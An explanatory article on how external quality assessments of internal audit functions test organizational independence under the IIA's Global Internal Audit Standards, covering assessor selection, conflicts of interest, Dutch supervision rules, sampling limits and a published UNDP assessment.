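# External quality assessments as evidence that internal audit is independent

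## What internal audit is and what its claim of independence means

An internal audit function is the staff or contracted firm that examines an organization's governance, risk management and controls and reports to its board. The board is the highest body that oversees management, and it usually deals with internal audit through an audit committee of directors. Internal auditors examine the work of managers who could make their jobs harder, so they claim to be independent of management. The profession's rules require an external quality assessment at least once every five years, in which an outside assessor tests that claim along with the rest of the function's work. Regulators, investors, insurers and researchers sometimes see the results and must decide how much they prove.

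### What internal auditors do

Most internal audit work is assurance, which means comparing how an activity works with how it should work and telling the board and the responsible managers about the gaps. In a purchasing department, for example, an auditor might select fifty payments and check whether someone other than the buyer approved each one. Internal auditors also give advice, such as on the design of a new payment system. When they do, they should not take on management's responsibilities, partly because they may have to audit the system later.

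External auditors belong to an outside accounting firm and give a formal opinion on the company's financial statements. At a listed company, that opinion is public. Internal auditors cover a wider range of subjects, from data security to factory safety, and their reports normally stay inside the company. Internal auditors need not be employees, because a company may hire an outside firm to do all its internal auditing. That firm is then the internal audit function.

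Risk and compliance staff are easy to mistake for internal auditors because they also focus on what could go wrong, but they are part of management. They write policies, set limits, check whether people follow them, and answer to an executive. Practitioners call the managers who run an activity the first line, risk and compliance staff the second line, and internal audit the third line. Internal auditors examine the compliance department just as they examine purchasing. A company with a large compliance or safety team may therefore have no internal audit function.

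### Two bosses

The chief audit executive, the person who leads internal audit whatever their job title, reports to both the board and an executive. The board approves the function's mandate and decides on the chief audit executive's appointment and pay. The executive, often the chief executive or the chief financial officer, handles daily administration such as office space and expense claims. Internal auditors call the reporting line to the board functional and the line to the executive administrative.

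This is a compromise. Internal auditors need desks, a payroll and access to the company's systems, and a board that meets a few times a year can't provide these. But whoever decides whether the chief audit executive keeps the job has considerable influence over what goes into the reports, so that decision belongs to the board. The profession's previous rules, which *Standards Update Mapping new to old* reproduces, described this "dual-reporting relationship" as a way to give the chief audit executive direct and unrestricted access to both the board and senior management.

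The everyday word "independent" covers two ideas. Organizational independence is a position and reporting line that let internal audit work without interference from management. Objectivity is an individual auditor's unbiased state of mind. Either can exist without the other. If a payroll manager moves to internal audit in March and leads an audit of payroll in June, their objectivity is in doubt because they are reviewing their own past work, even if the function reports to the board exactly as it should. If an auditor with no ties to payroll finds serious errors there, and the chief financial officer, who sets the audit team's bonuses, orders a softer report, the function is not independent even though the auditor was objective.

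The difference matters to anyone reading an assessment because a reporting line is easier to document than a state of mind. An assessor can find the reporting line in a charter or committee minutes, but has to infer the state of mind from things like past jobs, declared conflicts of interest and the quality of the work.

### The Standards

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, sets the rules. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) ("the Standards") appeared on 9 January 2024 and took effect a year later. They are divided into five domains, which contain 15 principles, with 52 standards under those principles.

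| Domain | Subject | Principles | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Purpose of internal auditing | none | none |
| II | Ethics and professionalism | 5 | 13 |
| III | Governing the internal audit function | 3 | 9 |
| IV | Managing the internal audit function | 4 | 16 |
| V | Performing internal audit services | 3 | 14 |

Objectivity has its own principle in Domain II, with three standards. Organizational independence has a single standard, 7.1, in Domain III, though several nearby standards are also relevant to it, such as those on board support and resources. An overall verdict on an internal audit function therefore mostly concerns other things, including training, planning and record-keeping.

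Each standard starts with requirements, which use "must". Considerations for implementation follow, using "should" and "may" to describe common or preferred practice, and examples of evidence come last. The IIA includes the examples to help functions prepare for quality assessments, but says they are neither compulsory nor the only way to demonstrate conformance. A function therefore knows in advance what kind of documents an assessor will look for.

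Domain III has an extra ingredient. A professional body can tell auditors what to do, but it has no authority over the directors and executives on whom their independence depends. The Standards deal with this through essential conditions, which set out what the board and senior management should do so that internal audit can work. One of them, for instance, has the board go over the internal audit charter with the chief audit executive to consider changes in the organization, such as the arrival of a new chief audit executive. (The charter is the formal document that records the function's mandate, position and reporting relationships.)

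An internal audit function can conform without meeting every requirement to the letter. The IIA accepts that a function may occasionally be unable to meet one, typically because it is small or because of its sector or country, and still achieve what the standard intends by other means. The chief audit executive then has to document the reason and the substitute and tell the appropriate people. A reader who sees only the word "conforms" can't tell whether the function made any such substitutions.

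An assessment from before 2025 will normally rest on the 2017 *International Standards for the Professional Practice of Internal Auditing*. The IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024) matches that version to the current one line by line. The 2017 text had separate attribute standards (about the auditors and their organization) and performance standards (about the work), alongside a code of ethics, a definition of internal auditing and some other mandatory statements. The IIA has since dropped the division and combined everything into one document. In 2017 "should" meant that the IIA expected conformance unless circumstances justified a departure, but it now marks only common and preferred practice. A function that also follows another body's rules must now mention them in its communications, which was previously optional.

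The material on governance grew the most. The accounting firm BDO's *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024* counts 22 pages for Domain III alone, against 25 for all the old attribute and performance standards. Page counts probably exaggerate the change, since the new pages include advice and examples, and BDO lists the charter, organizational independence and objectivity among the topics the old text already covered. Still, assessors working under the old standards had much less written material to test against.

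Both texts will remain relevant for some time. According to the IIA's *Quality services frequently asked questions*, a function whose assessment was due in 2025 could bring it forward to 2024 and have it done under the old rules. A function that did so in December 2024 needs no new assessment until December 2029.

### Who has to follow them

The IIA intends the Standards for anyone who provides internal audit services, whether employee or contractor, but it cannot make a company adopt them. In practice they bind the IIA's members, whom it can discipline, and organizations that choose to adopt them, usually by writing them into the charter. Some bodies must follow the Standards because a law or regulator requires it. Public-sector functions also have to fit the Standards around the laws and funding structures of government, which is the subject of much of the IIA's *How to Implement Global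 Internal Audit Standards Public Sector*.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires listed companies to have an internal audit function but not to follow the Standards, so it does not require an external quality assessment. Under section 303A.07(c) of its Listed Company Manual, the function's purpose is to give management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of risk management and internal controls (Dunshee, *IPOs*, 2026). Companies may outsource the function to anyone except the firm that audits their accounts. Nasdaq does not require internal audit, though it had once proposed to, as the law firm Davis Polk noted when the NYSE last changed its own rule. Neither exchange's rules apply to privately held companies.

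That last change included a one-year transition period, approved by the SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, for companies that list through an initial public offering, a carve-out or a spin-off. In August 2026 the NYSE asked to extend the period to five years. The law firm Goodwin, in *NYSE Seeks to Extend Internal Audit Transition Period to Five Years* (2026), reports that the exchange's main reason is that young companies struggle to build an internal audit function while they are growing and meeting other new obligations. The exchange also argues that investors have other protection in the meantime, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on corporate financial reporting, requires companies to assess their internal controls and requires their chief executive and chief financial officer to sign certifications. Dunshee reports that the NYSE also points out that Nasdaq does not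 require an internal audit function.

The IIA first asked for more time to comment, in its *Request for Extension of the Comment Period* (2026), and then urged the SEC to reject the proposal, as Cohn (2026) reported on 9 September in *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*. A coalition led by the IIA pointed out that the requirement dates from the reforms after the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001. The coalition also warned that companies would operate without ongoing, objective assurance, according to CFO Brew's *NYSE proposal to push back internal audit timeline draws auditor opposition*. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since the NYSE competes with Nasdaq for listings and the IIA represents internal auditors. But the NYSE's substitute has an obvious gap, because the Sarbanes-Oxley assessments concern controls over financial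 reporting and do little to address risks that never show up in the accounts.

### The quality program and the conformance statement

An internal audit function that adopts the Standards must run a quality assurance and improvement program. Supervisors monitor ongoing work, and the function measures its own performance. It also periodically assesses itself against the Standards, and the chief audit executive reports the results to the board and senior management. At least every five years, the function must have an external quality assessment. The Standards permit a cheaper alternative, self-assessment with independent validation, in which the function rates itself and an outsider checks the result. In both cases, the assessor must be qualified and independent, and the result goes directly to the board.

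The five years run from the day the function formally adopts the Standards or, after its first external assessment, from the most recent one. A function may adopt the Standards long after it is founded, so even an old function may not yet be due for its first assessment. If the SEC approved the NYSE's proposal, a company could wait five years after listing to set up internal audit, adopt the Standards the same day, and not need its first external assessment until ten years after listing. A company that never adopted the Standards would not need an external assessment at all.

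What an outsider is most likely to come across is a conformance statement, a function's claim that it works in conformance with the Standards. It may stand in a single audit report or in the charter, or the company may repeat it elsewhere. Some cases are clear from the IIA's answers to common questions:

- A function may make the statement if it passed an external assessment within the past five years and its quality program still supports the claim. To pass, it needs one of the top two of four overall ratings, "full achievement" or "general achievement".
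- A function that has let the five years run out may not. A signed contract for a future assessment makes no difference, and the IIA can impose disciplinary sanctions on a chief audit executive who uses the phrase anyway.
- A function that got one of the two lower ratings may not, until it has resolved the deficiencies.

The IIA gives two answers on the same page about whether a new function that no outsider has yet assessed may make the statement. In the first, it may do so if its supervision and quality program support the statement, any gap analysis it has done (a kind of trial run) found no material discrepancies, and the organization commits to an external assessment within the five years. In the second, the function must first complete an external assessment and pass. The IIA may have meant the second answer only for functions whose five years have run out, since it goes on to dismiss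 contracts for assessments after the end of the cycle, but the first sentence of that answer doesn't restrict it to them. The IIA's advice on dating the start of the five years suggests the more lenient first answer. It lists use of the phrase "conducted in conformance with the Standards" in audit reports as evidence of adoption, which makes sense only if some functions use the phrase before anyone has assessed them.

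After a failed assessment, the chief audit executive reviews the corrections with the audit committee. Once the committee accepts them, the internal audit function may consider itself in conformance with the IIA's standards again and resume saying so. The IIA recommends a follow-up assessment by an outsider but does not require one.

The same sentence can therefore rest on a recent pass, a new function's assessment of itself, or an audit committee's belief that an old failure has been corrected. An outsider who wants to know which should ask for the date and result of the last external assessment, and preferably for the assessor's report. Even the report gives the outsider only the assessor's rating, not a direct view of the function. If the chief financial officer asked internal audit to soften a report, nobody outside the company saw it happen, and the assessor probably didn't either. Whether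 a regulator or an investor could rely on such a rating when judging an AI company depends on how likely an assessor is to discover that kind of pressure and mark the function down for it.

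## Who carries out the assessment and who chooses them

The chief audit executive usually leads the search for an external assessor, who will then judge the executive's own work. An assessor who reports that internal audit gave in to management is therefore criticizing the client. The board should act as a safeguard, and how well it does so depends partly on the rules and partly on how much interest the directors take in the assessment.

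### The clauses of Standard 8.4

The IIA's Standard 8.4 has only three outright requirements. The chief audit executive must plan an external assessment and discuss the plan with the board. At least once every five years, a qualified, independent assessor or team must carry out the assessment or validate a self-assessment. At least one member of the team must hold an active Certified Internal Auditor designation, which the IIA awards.

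The board's responsibilities are set out as essential conditions. The board approves the assessment plan, including the scope, the assessor's competence and independence, and the reasons for choosing a self-assessment if the chief audit executive prefers one. It requires the assessor to send it the complete results directly, so that the chief audit executive can't soften them. Afterwards it approves the plan for correcting deficiencies and follows its progress. If an audit committee has no interest in the report, IIA Netherlands' *Scaling Guidelines, based on GIAS* (2024) instructs assessors to confirm this with the committee's chair and record it as a finding.

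The certificate is the only qualification that the IIA requires of an assessor. It also suggests choosing someone who has led an internal audit function, knows the industry, has done assessments before and has taken a course that the IIA recognizes. According to the IIA's *Report on the Standard-setting and Public Comment Processes* (2024), an earlier draft would have made IIA-approved training compulsory for assessors and allowed a self-assessment only once every ten years. Of the 433 people who answered the survey question on these requirements, 53% disagreed with them and 35% agreed. Some thought full assessments too expensive for small functions, and others objected to the training or the certificate. The IIA kept the certificate, made the training optional and dropped the ten-year limit, so a function can now rely on self-assessments indefinitely.

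The assessor must be independent, but the standard's explanation of what that means is also advisory. The IIA asks the chief audit executive to consider an assessor's past, present and expected future ties to the organization, such as auditing its financial statements, helping the internal audit function, advising on risk management or taking part in the function's internal quality assessments. These ties are possible problems to weigh, and the IIA doesn't say how long ago a former employee must have left. It does say that people from another department, a parent company or a sister company are not independent. The same applies to anyone from a body that regularly oversees the organization, which on a plain reading rules out a bank's own supervisor.

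### When the five years start

An internal audit function has five years to get its first external assessment, counted from the date it formally adopts the Standards. Adoption need not involve anyone outside the company, and if the date is in doubt, an assessor has to reconstruct it from committee minutes, changes to the charter or the first audit report that mentions conformance. The IIA says adoption usually coincides with the creation of the function, but a function that started work in 2022 and adopted the Standards in 2026 could go until 2031, nine years after it started, without an external assessment.

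The IIA is not quite consistent about when the five years start. In an answer about companies that switch between outsourced and in-house auditing, it counts them from when the function was "first enacted", then from adoption in the next sentence. The IIA's *When should our internal audit activity have an external QA?*, a support note last modified in September 2024, mentions only adoption, which seems the safer reading.

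A department can also change a lot in five years, so a valid rating may describe a team that has since left. The IIA suggests considering an earlier assessment after a change of chief audit executive, a merger of audit functions or heavy staff turnover, but doesn't require one.

Hersh (2024), in *INSIGHTS to Quality*, offered functions due for assessment in 2025 "or beyond" the option of bringing it forward to 2024 and using the old standards. Hersh was a director of IIA Quality Services, the IIA's assessment business, which was selling assessments that year. A function due in 2027 could have taken the advice and not faced an assessment under the current Standards until 2029.

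### Three forms of assessment

| Form | Who gathers the evidence | What the outsider does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment | The outside team | Reviews audit files, runs surveys and interviews, decides the ratings | Highest fee, less work for the function |
| Self-assessment with independent validation | The function's own staff | Repeats a sample of the work, interviews key people, agrees or dissents | Lower fee, much more work for the function |
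| Peer review | Auditors from other organizations, or the function's own staff if the peers only validate | Either of the above | Mainly the participants' time |

The IIA prices each assessment in an individual proposal, so there is little public information on cost beyond this ranking. It suggests that a small function ask its local IIA chapter, which may be able to help with a validation at minimal cost.

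In a self-assessment, the outside validator does a small share of the work. According to the IIA's *Self-Assessment with Independent Validation*, a manual chapter written for the previous standards, a team overseen by the chief audit executive fills in the planning guides, sends out the surveys, tests the audit files, rates the function and writes the report. Survey answers normally go straight to the validator, who also repeats some of the tests and may open files that the internal team did not. The validator must interview at least the chair of the board committee that oversees internal audit, the chief executive, the executive to whom internal audit reports administratively and the external audit partner. The validator and the chief audit executive together arrange any further stakeholder interviews. A validator who disagrees with the self-assessment can add dissenting wording to the report.

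Those four people are sensible choices for a question about independence, but they don't include the junior auditor whose finding disappeared from a draft. The larger weakness is that the staff who collect the evidence work for the chief audit executive. If the chief audit executive gave in to the chief financial officer, the function would have to report its own failure, or the validator would have to find it during a much shorter visit. The IIA says only that a full assessment is "perhaps" more robust. But IIA-Australia's *Quality Pre-Assessment* (2026) explains that the IIA reserves its new quality certification for functions that earn the top rating in a full assessment.

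The term "peer review" describes who the assessors are, although IIA-Australia's *External Quality Assessment* (2025) lists it as a separate method. Peers can do a full assessment or validate a self-assessment. Peer review is familiar in British local government, where CIPFA, the professional body for public finance, accepts it if it meets the other requirements. For example, the head of assurance at the London borough of Barking and Dagenham assessed Chelmsford City Council's internal auditors (Martin, 2025, in *Internal Audit Performance External Quality Assessment*).

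The IIA does not accept reciprocal reviews, in which two organizations assess each other. If company A fails company B this year, B can fail A next year, and both know it. With three or more organizations in rotation, A can assess B, B can assess C and C can assess A, so that nobody rates their own assessor. The IIA says such reviews "may" count as independent. Rotation removes direct retaliation, but everyone in the group still benefits if everyone is lenient, and a harsh assessor will presumably face complaints from peers. The IIA also warns that peer reviews may not appear independent.

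### Who hires the assessor, and what else the assessor sells

The IIA considers it best practice for the audit committee to be directly involved in choosing the assessor, the method and the price. But when a company has outsourced all its internal auditing, whoever negotiated the outsourcing contract is responsible for starting the assessment. The IIA gives the chief financial officer and the corporate controller as examples. The assessment then looks like weaker evidence of independence, because the assessor would have to determine whether the chief financial officer, who may have hired them, interferes with internal audit.

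Some audit providers commission assessments of themselves. MIAA, which provides internal audit to public bodies in England, appointed CIPFA to assess it and prepared a summary for client councils that had not yet had their own assessments. The summary may help the councils judge how MIAA works in general, but the IIA holds that an assessment of a provider is not sufficient evidence about its work for any particular client.

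An assessor may also want other business from the company, since large accounting firms do these assessments and also sell audits and consulting. The IIA says that using the company's external auditor may be a conflict of interest, and leaves the chief audit executive and the board to decide. In *Selecting an External Quality Assessment (EQA) Assessor* (2025), IIA-Australia expects individual assessors to give their own opinion, uninfluenced by their employer's commercial interests. It is hard to see how a client, let alone an outsider, could check that.

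The professional institutes have a conflict of their own. The IIA writes the Standards, awards the certificate that every assessment team needs, publishes the manual, trains assessors and sells assessments. Its *External Quality Assessment Report* (2026), for example, presents the results of its assessment of the city auditor's office in Edmonton, Canada. IIA-Australia describes assessments as one of its primary offerings. Britain's Chartered IIA sells assessments alongside readiness reviews and advice on audit strategy and methods, according to its *Quality Services evolved*. It also offers to "guide and challenge" a function's staff throughout a self-assessment that its own assessors then validate. That comes close to taking part in an internal quality assessment, which the IIA lists as a potential impairment.

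I would not conclude from this that the institutes' ratings are for sale. Few people have both run an internal audit function and studied 52 standards closely, and most of them probably work for the institutes, the accounting firms or other companies' audit departments. Excluding all of them would leave independent assessors who don't know what to look for. The IIA also has some protection against writing rules to increase its own sales. A board of volunteer practitioners drafts the Standards, and a council monitors the process. The council's members have come from bodies such as the World Bank and the OECD. The IIA also dropped the compulsory training in the draft, which would have brought it business. But the council monitors how the IIA sets standards, not how assessors apply them, and the IIA does not certify assessors.

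### Pre-assessments

An internal audit function can also pay for a trial assessment before the full one. The IIA calls its version a gap assessment, reports the results directly to the chief audit executive and advertises it as a way to "maximize your opportunity" to earn the top rating. IIA-Australia describes a two-stage process. An outside assessor first identifies shortcomings and offers guidance on correcting them, and the full assessment follows once the function has made improvements. The audit committee receives the second report but generally not the first. IIA-Australia asks that the assessor be independent of the organization at both stages, but it does not ask for a different assessor at each stage.

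There is a reasonable case for keeping the first report private. A new chief audit executive will probably be more willing to show an assessor the worst files if the directors won't read about them. IIA-Australia says many internal auditors don't know the Standards as well as they should. It quotes chief audit executives who found the assessment as good as a training course and made improvements they would otherwise have put off. If the function really has improved, a higher rating is accurate.

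It also says that chief audit executives who commission a pre-assessment are more likely to get a higher rating. It offers testimonials but no figures, though the claim is probably true. An outsider who sees the higher rating can't tell whether it reflects better auditing or better paperwork. Much of the evidence on organizational independence consists of charters and minutes, which an internal audit function can put in order within months without any change in how the chief financial officer treats its reports. The board may not be able to tell either. The Standards advise chief audit executives to tell the board the results of internal and external quality assessments done under their direction or with their assistance. That seems to include pre-assessments, so a board that wants to know about them should ask.

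### The Dutch supervisor

The Netherlands limits the client's choice of assessor. Under rules adopted by IIA Nederland (2024), a supervisory body known by its Dutch initials, TKT, checks in advance that the people in charge of assessments have the necessary experience. The internal audit function still chooses and pays the assessor, but the chief audit executive must choose from the approved organizations listed on the institute's website.

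The chief audit executive must send TKT the full report within a month of the assessment's end, whatever the result. TKT checks that the reasoning supports the verdict and can demand the assessor's working papers. If the internal audit function fails, it must correct the problems and pass a reassessment within twelve months. The IIA's general guidance requires only that the audit committee be satisfied with the corrections. If the function fails again, the institute's board can expel the chief audit executive or start disciplinary proceedings against them.

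The conflict rules are also more specific. They cover an assessor that audited the accounts, supported internal audit or gave related advice during the current or previous calendar year. Such an assessor may still take the job, but the safeguards must appear in both the engagement letter and the report. TKT has also made common scoring rules mandatory, so that the result depends less on who did the assessment.

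Since January 2026 TKT has had stricter rules on which audit files an assessor reads, after finding that reports seldom explained the selection. Under IIA Nederland's *Aantal te beoordelen opdrachten bij kwaliteitstoetsingen* (2025), the assessor chooses from a list of all the audits of the past twelve months and can't rely only on the chief audit executive's suggestions. A function with 30 staff must have at least ten files reviewed. TKT calls the minimum binding, but the same document lets assessors depart from the guideline if they explain why. Files used in a pre-assessment don't count. This seems a good compromise, since the function can still learn from a trial run but can't present the same files again, though it doesn't address a charter that has been tidied up beforehand.

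Assessments still run late despite supervision. TKT can postpone an assessment by up to a year, and it complained in IIA Nederland's *TKT terugblik 2023 en plan 2024* that it had to do so relatively often. Of 59 assessments due in 2021, 19 dropped out because the audit function had closed, no longer had a member of the institute or had been assessed as part of a foreign audit function. Assessors had completed 36 of the other 40 by the end of October 2023.

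TKT is also not fully separate from the people it supervises. Its members are not allowed to work for an assessing organization, but IIA Nederland's board appoints them, and IIA Nederland runs its own assessment service, KIN. The institute's annual report, *Verenigingsverslag 2023*, includes both TKT and KIN among the association's activities. According to IIA Nederland's *Overzicht getoetste organisaties*, KIN did 11 of the 26 assessments against IIA standards in 2023, one of them jointly with the French institute.

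That list is public and names each organization and its assessor, so anyone can check whether an organization has used the same assessor for a long time. Rabobank, a large Dutch bank, used the institute's own assessors in 2013, 2018 and 2023. The Dutch central bank used the institute in 2012, KPMG in 2018 and EY in 2023. But IIA Nederland's rules provide for listing only organizations with a positive result, and the reports stay confidential. An organization missing from the list may have failed or obtained a postponement, or it may have no member of the institute on its audit staff.

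## How assessors test organizational independence

An assessor usually has a week or two on site to find out whether managers interfere with an internal audit function. Most of what the assessor sees comes from the function itself or from people the chief audit executive helped to choose. This evidence is enough to find a bad reporting line, but unwritten pressure is much harder to detect.

### From document request to closing meeting

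Assessors work from the IIA's *Quality Assessment Manual, 2024 Edition*. An older IIA chapter, *Full External Assessment*, describes the steps under the previous standards. The steps have probably changed little, since the new edition also covers choosing a team and requesting data in advance, according to IIA Belgium's *Quality Assessment eBook*.

Before the visit, the internal audit function fills in planning guides and supplies documents, including its charter. The assessor and the chief audit executive then agree on whom to survey and interview. Surveys go to executives, operating managers and audit staff. The chief audit executive also completes them, predicting how each group will answer, and the assessor uses the interviews to follow up any large gap between prediction and result. For example, the assessor might ask about access to records if the chief audit executive expected the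 audit staff to praise it and they didn't.

On site, the assessor reads audit files and interviews directors, executives, managers and auditors. The IIA considers the interviews one of the most valuable parts of the visit but wants assessors to back up what they hear with "hard evidence" whenever possible. This protects the audit function from a manager with a grudge, but it also makes it difficult to use an auditor's account of an unrecorded conversation.

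The assessor raises problems with the chief audit executive as they come up, so that none are a surprise at the closing meeting. The chief audit executive decides who attends that meeting, with advice from the assessor, and later receives a draft report and responds with an action plan. In the older procedure, even the final report normally went to the chief audit executive, with copies for the audit committee. The board must now get the complete results directly, but under these steps the chief audit executive still hears them first. Internal auditors treat the managers they audit in much the same way. This is a good way to catch factual errors, but it also gives the chief audit executive time to argue about the wording.

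### The 21 requirements of Standard 7.1

IIA Netherlands splits Standard 7.1, on organizational independence, into 21 requirements in the scoring guidelines that Dutch assessors must use. Nine concern the chief audit executive, seven the board and five senior management, so more than half depend on people over whom the internal audit function has no authority. A shortfall on any of the seven critical requirements lowers the rating for the whole standard, but partial shortfalls on two of the others do not necessarily lower it.

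| Subject | Requirements | Critical | Evidence an assessor can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual confirmation to the board | 1 | 1 | The confirmation, board minutes |
| Reporting lines in the charter | 2, 9 | 2 | Charter, organization chart |
| Other roles of the chief audit executive | 3–8, 14, 15, 19 | 3 | Charter, job description, minutes, contracts with outside auditors |
| Direct access to the board | 10, 12, 18 | 10, 18 | Charter, meeting agendas, interviews with directors |
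| Appointment, removal and pay | 11, 20, 21 | none | Minutes, appointment and pay records |
| Freedom from interference | 13, 16, 17 | 13, 17 | Organization chart, interviews, surveys, draft reports |

At least once a year, the chief audit executive must confirm to the board that the internal audit function is independent and report any incident that may have impaired its independence. A reported incident is good evidence because the assessor can check what the board did about it. A confirmation that lists no incidents is weaker evidence. The chief audit executive has the most to lose from admitting to having given in to the chief financial officer, and the confirmation would look the same whether there was no interference or it went unreported.

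The charter is the easiest thing to check. It must set out the function's position and reporting lines, which the assessor can compare with the audit committee's charter. If the organization's structure doesn't support independence, the chief audit executive must record why, along with any safeguards. A function may therefore conform partly by disclosing a poor structure, and an outsider who has the charter should look for such a disclosure.

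*External Quality Assessment Successful Practices and Enhancement Observations* (Kahl, 2025) collects themes from the IIA's early assessments under the current Standards. One is that the chief audit executive should report administratively to the chief executive rather than to a subordinate executive whose area internal audit examines. Kahl lists this as an opportunity for enhancement, so a function with a good rating may still report administratively to the chief financial officer.

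Nine of the 21 requirements deal with other jobs that the chief audit executive may hold, such as running risk management or compliance. The IIA's earlier guidance, *Standard 1110 Organizational Independence*, recommended against such operational responsibilities because internal audit may have to examine them. The current standard allows them with safeguards. The chief audit executive must discuss the roles with the board and senior management, describe any continuing ones in the charter, and arrange for someone else to audit those areas, such as an outside firm that reports to the board. If the extra job was temporary, an independent third party must provide the assurance for another 12 months after it ends.

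Assessors can use documents to check whether a contract with an outside auditor exists, but documents are less reliable for identifying informal roles. For example, a chief audit executive may spend three months helping the chief financial officer design new controls, as a favor, without ever being given a second job title that would appear in the records.

The critical requirements for access to the board are that the board establish a direct reporting relationship and that senior management recognize it. The board must also meet privately with the chief audit executive, but this requirement is not critical. Under the old standards, *Standard 1100 Independence and objectivity*, from the accountancy body ACCA, recommended at least one private meeting a year, ideally before a formal committee meeting. An agenda can prove that such a meeting took place but probably not what anyone said. The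 assessor will learn more by asking the committee's chair for an example of something the chief audit executive raised that management would have preferred to keep quiet.

When a board committee approves everything, its minutes may not show whether it studied the audit plan and agreed with it or approved it without reading it. Questions and amendments in the minutes suggest that the committee did review the plan, as does a director who can remember an argument about it.

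None of the requirements on appointment, removal and pay is critical. This is surprising, since control over the chief audit executive's job is the most obvious way to influence what internal audit reports. Under the Dutch scoring method, a partial shortfall here would still leave the standard at "general conformance" if there were no other shortfalls. However, in a serious case, such as a chief executive dismissing the chief audit executive without the board's authority, an assessor might also find a failure of the direct reporting relationship.

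Pay and appointment records show who signed off on those decisions, but they don't show a threat that worked without being carried out, or a new chief audit executive who has become cautious after seeing what happened to the last one. Former chief audit executives may know more about such pressure than anyone, but the IIA's list of people to interview doesn't include them.

The last group, freedom from interference, is closest to what an outsider wants to know. Under its two critical requirements, the board must insist that internal audit be placed high enough in the organization to work without interference, and management must place it there. A further requirement, which is not critical, is that the board must engage with senior management to ensure that nobody interferes when internal audit chooses what to examine, does the work and communicates the results. An organization chart is good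 evidence of internal audit's position, but to judge whether anyone has interfered, the assessor has to rely on interviews, surveys and any surviving drafts.

Some related standards help by forbidding auditors to conceal findings and requiring the chief audit executive to tell the board about disagreements with management that could affect the function's ability to do its job. Dutch assessors must also give the lowest rating on honesty and professional courage if auditors don't feel supported in reporting legitimate results. But IIA Netherlands accepts that auditors' behavior is often difficult to determine. Assessors therefore mostly rate the measures that encourage good behavior, such as ethics training, and how the chief audit executive handled known incidents, so an unreported incident will not affect the score.

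Suppose the chief financial officer makes it known that they don't want an audit of how the company records revenue, and the chief audit executive leaves it out of the plan. The board then approves the plan without knowing anything is missing. An assessor's best chance of noticing is to compare the plan with the company's list of major risks and ask why a large one has gone unaudited. The comparison won't reveal the omission if the list also leaves out that risk, which is quite possible when internal audit draws up the list after consulting the same managers.

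A softened finding is easier to detect if someone wrote down the original version. If a finding is rated "serious" in the draft and "moderate" in the final report, the assessor can ask who changed the rating and why. But if a supervisor informally persuaded the auditor to lower the rating before the draft was written, the file will contain only a moderate finding and evidence that supports it.

### How far back the assessor looks, and at which files

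An external assessment takes place every five years but does not cover the whole five years. IIA Netherlands tells assessors to judge the current situation and to look at files from a short recent period, such as the past six, 12 or 18 months (10% to 30% of the cycle). It reasons that assessments are meant for learning and improvement, so there is little point in examining practices that the function has since changed. The IIA likewise describes the conclusions as applying at a "point in time", usually the last day of fieldwork, and gives more weight to evidence close to that date.

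Examining recent months makes sense for improving a department, but it is less helpful to an insurer who wants to know whether management suppressed a report three years ago. The company also knows roughly when the assessment will happen, so the months the assessor examines are not a random sample of the five years between assessments. A chief financial officer who wanted a good rating could avoid interfering with internal audit for a while beforehand.

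The Dutch rules on how many files an assessor must select changed in January 2026, but only for functions with more than 15 staff. IIA Nederland sets a minimum of three files for a function with up to five staff, half the number of staff for 6 to 15, and a third for 16 to 100, with at least seven files. Above 100 staff, the fraction drops to a sixth, with at least 20 files. As a result, a function with 100 staff needs about 33 files, while one with 102 needs only 20. The assessor must spread the selection across subjects, parts of the audit function and lead auditors, so that one excellent team's work isn't taken as representative of the whole function.

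Assessors sample only completed audits, meaning those with a final report, so they can't select an audit that management persuaded the internal audit function to abandon. They could discover such an audit by comparing the list of completed audits with the plan the board approved, but the sampling rules don't require that comparison.

Assessors may also miss a softened report because they review only a sample of files. If a function completes 60 audits in a year and the assessor picks ten at random, a single softened report has a 17% chance of being selected. If managers got three reports softened, the chance of selecting at least one is 43%. The assessor then has to notice that something is wrong while reading the file mainly for another purpose. In the Dutch system, the file reviews count toward the ratings for how auditors plan, perform and report their work, not toward the rating for Standard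 7.1.

### UNDP: conforming, with advice to become more independent

Most assessment reports stay confidential, but some United Nations bodies publish theirs. In 2022 an IIA team assessed the Office of Audit and Investigations at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). According to the IIA's *Internal Audit* (2022), the team gave the office the highest of the three ratings then in use, "generally conforms", both overall and on every standard it scored, including those on independence.

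The team interviewed 17 people, including UNDP's chief executive, the Administrator, and the president of the Executive Board, on which member states sit. It also held eight workshops with audit staff and read 21 audit files. Its review covered 2020 to September 2022, a considerably longer period than the Dutch guidelines suggest.

The report's assessment of independence relies heavily on a paper that the audit office wrote about itself and presented to the Executive Board that August. There was considerable evidence for the office's independence. Its charter prohibited interference by senior management, its director could serve at most two five-year terms and had unrestricted access to the Executive Board, and it had recently begun sending audit reports to the board as soon as it issued them.

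But the Administrator had approved the charter and also appointed the advisory committee that did much of an audit committee's work. The assessors wrote that the committee therefore "lacks the independence normally associated with an audit committee". Its terms of reference made it an adviser to the Administrator and gave it no oversight role. Neither the committee nor the audit office reported functionally to the Executive Board.

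The old Standard 1110 helps explain how UNDP could conform. It required the chief audit executive to report to a level that allowed internal audit to fulfill its responsibilities, and to confirm internal audit's independence to the board each year (IIA, 2016). Functional reporting to the board appeared only in the accompanying interpretation, which listed board approval of the charter and the audit plan as examples. An assessor could decide that UNDP met the requirement in all material respects even though it didn't follow those examples.

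The assessors then suggested changes in a separate section. They asked, for instance, whether the Executive Board should approve the audit plan, whether it should have a say in choosing the committee's members, and whether it would benefit from its own audit committee. They addressed these questions to the Executive Board, the Administrator and the committee because the audit office had no power to redesign its own oversight. They also noted that other UN bodies had similar arrangements.

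A reader who saw only the overall rating would have missed all this. The detailed scorecard is better because it cites the section on oversight beside each of the main independence standards. UNDP's earlier assessments were in 2012 and 2017, and the next is due by 2027. That assessment will be more demanding because the standard now includes a direct reporting relationship with the board among its essential conditions, although the audit office could still document its structural limits and the safeguards.

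The report has weaker evidence on actual interference than on structure. It cites the charter's prohibition of interference, the audit office's own annual statement that there had been none, and the office's generally good reputation among the people interviewed. This evidence is consistent with an independent office, but also with one that had occasionally yielded to pressure without reporting it.

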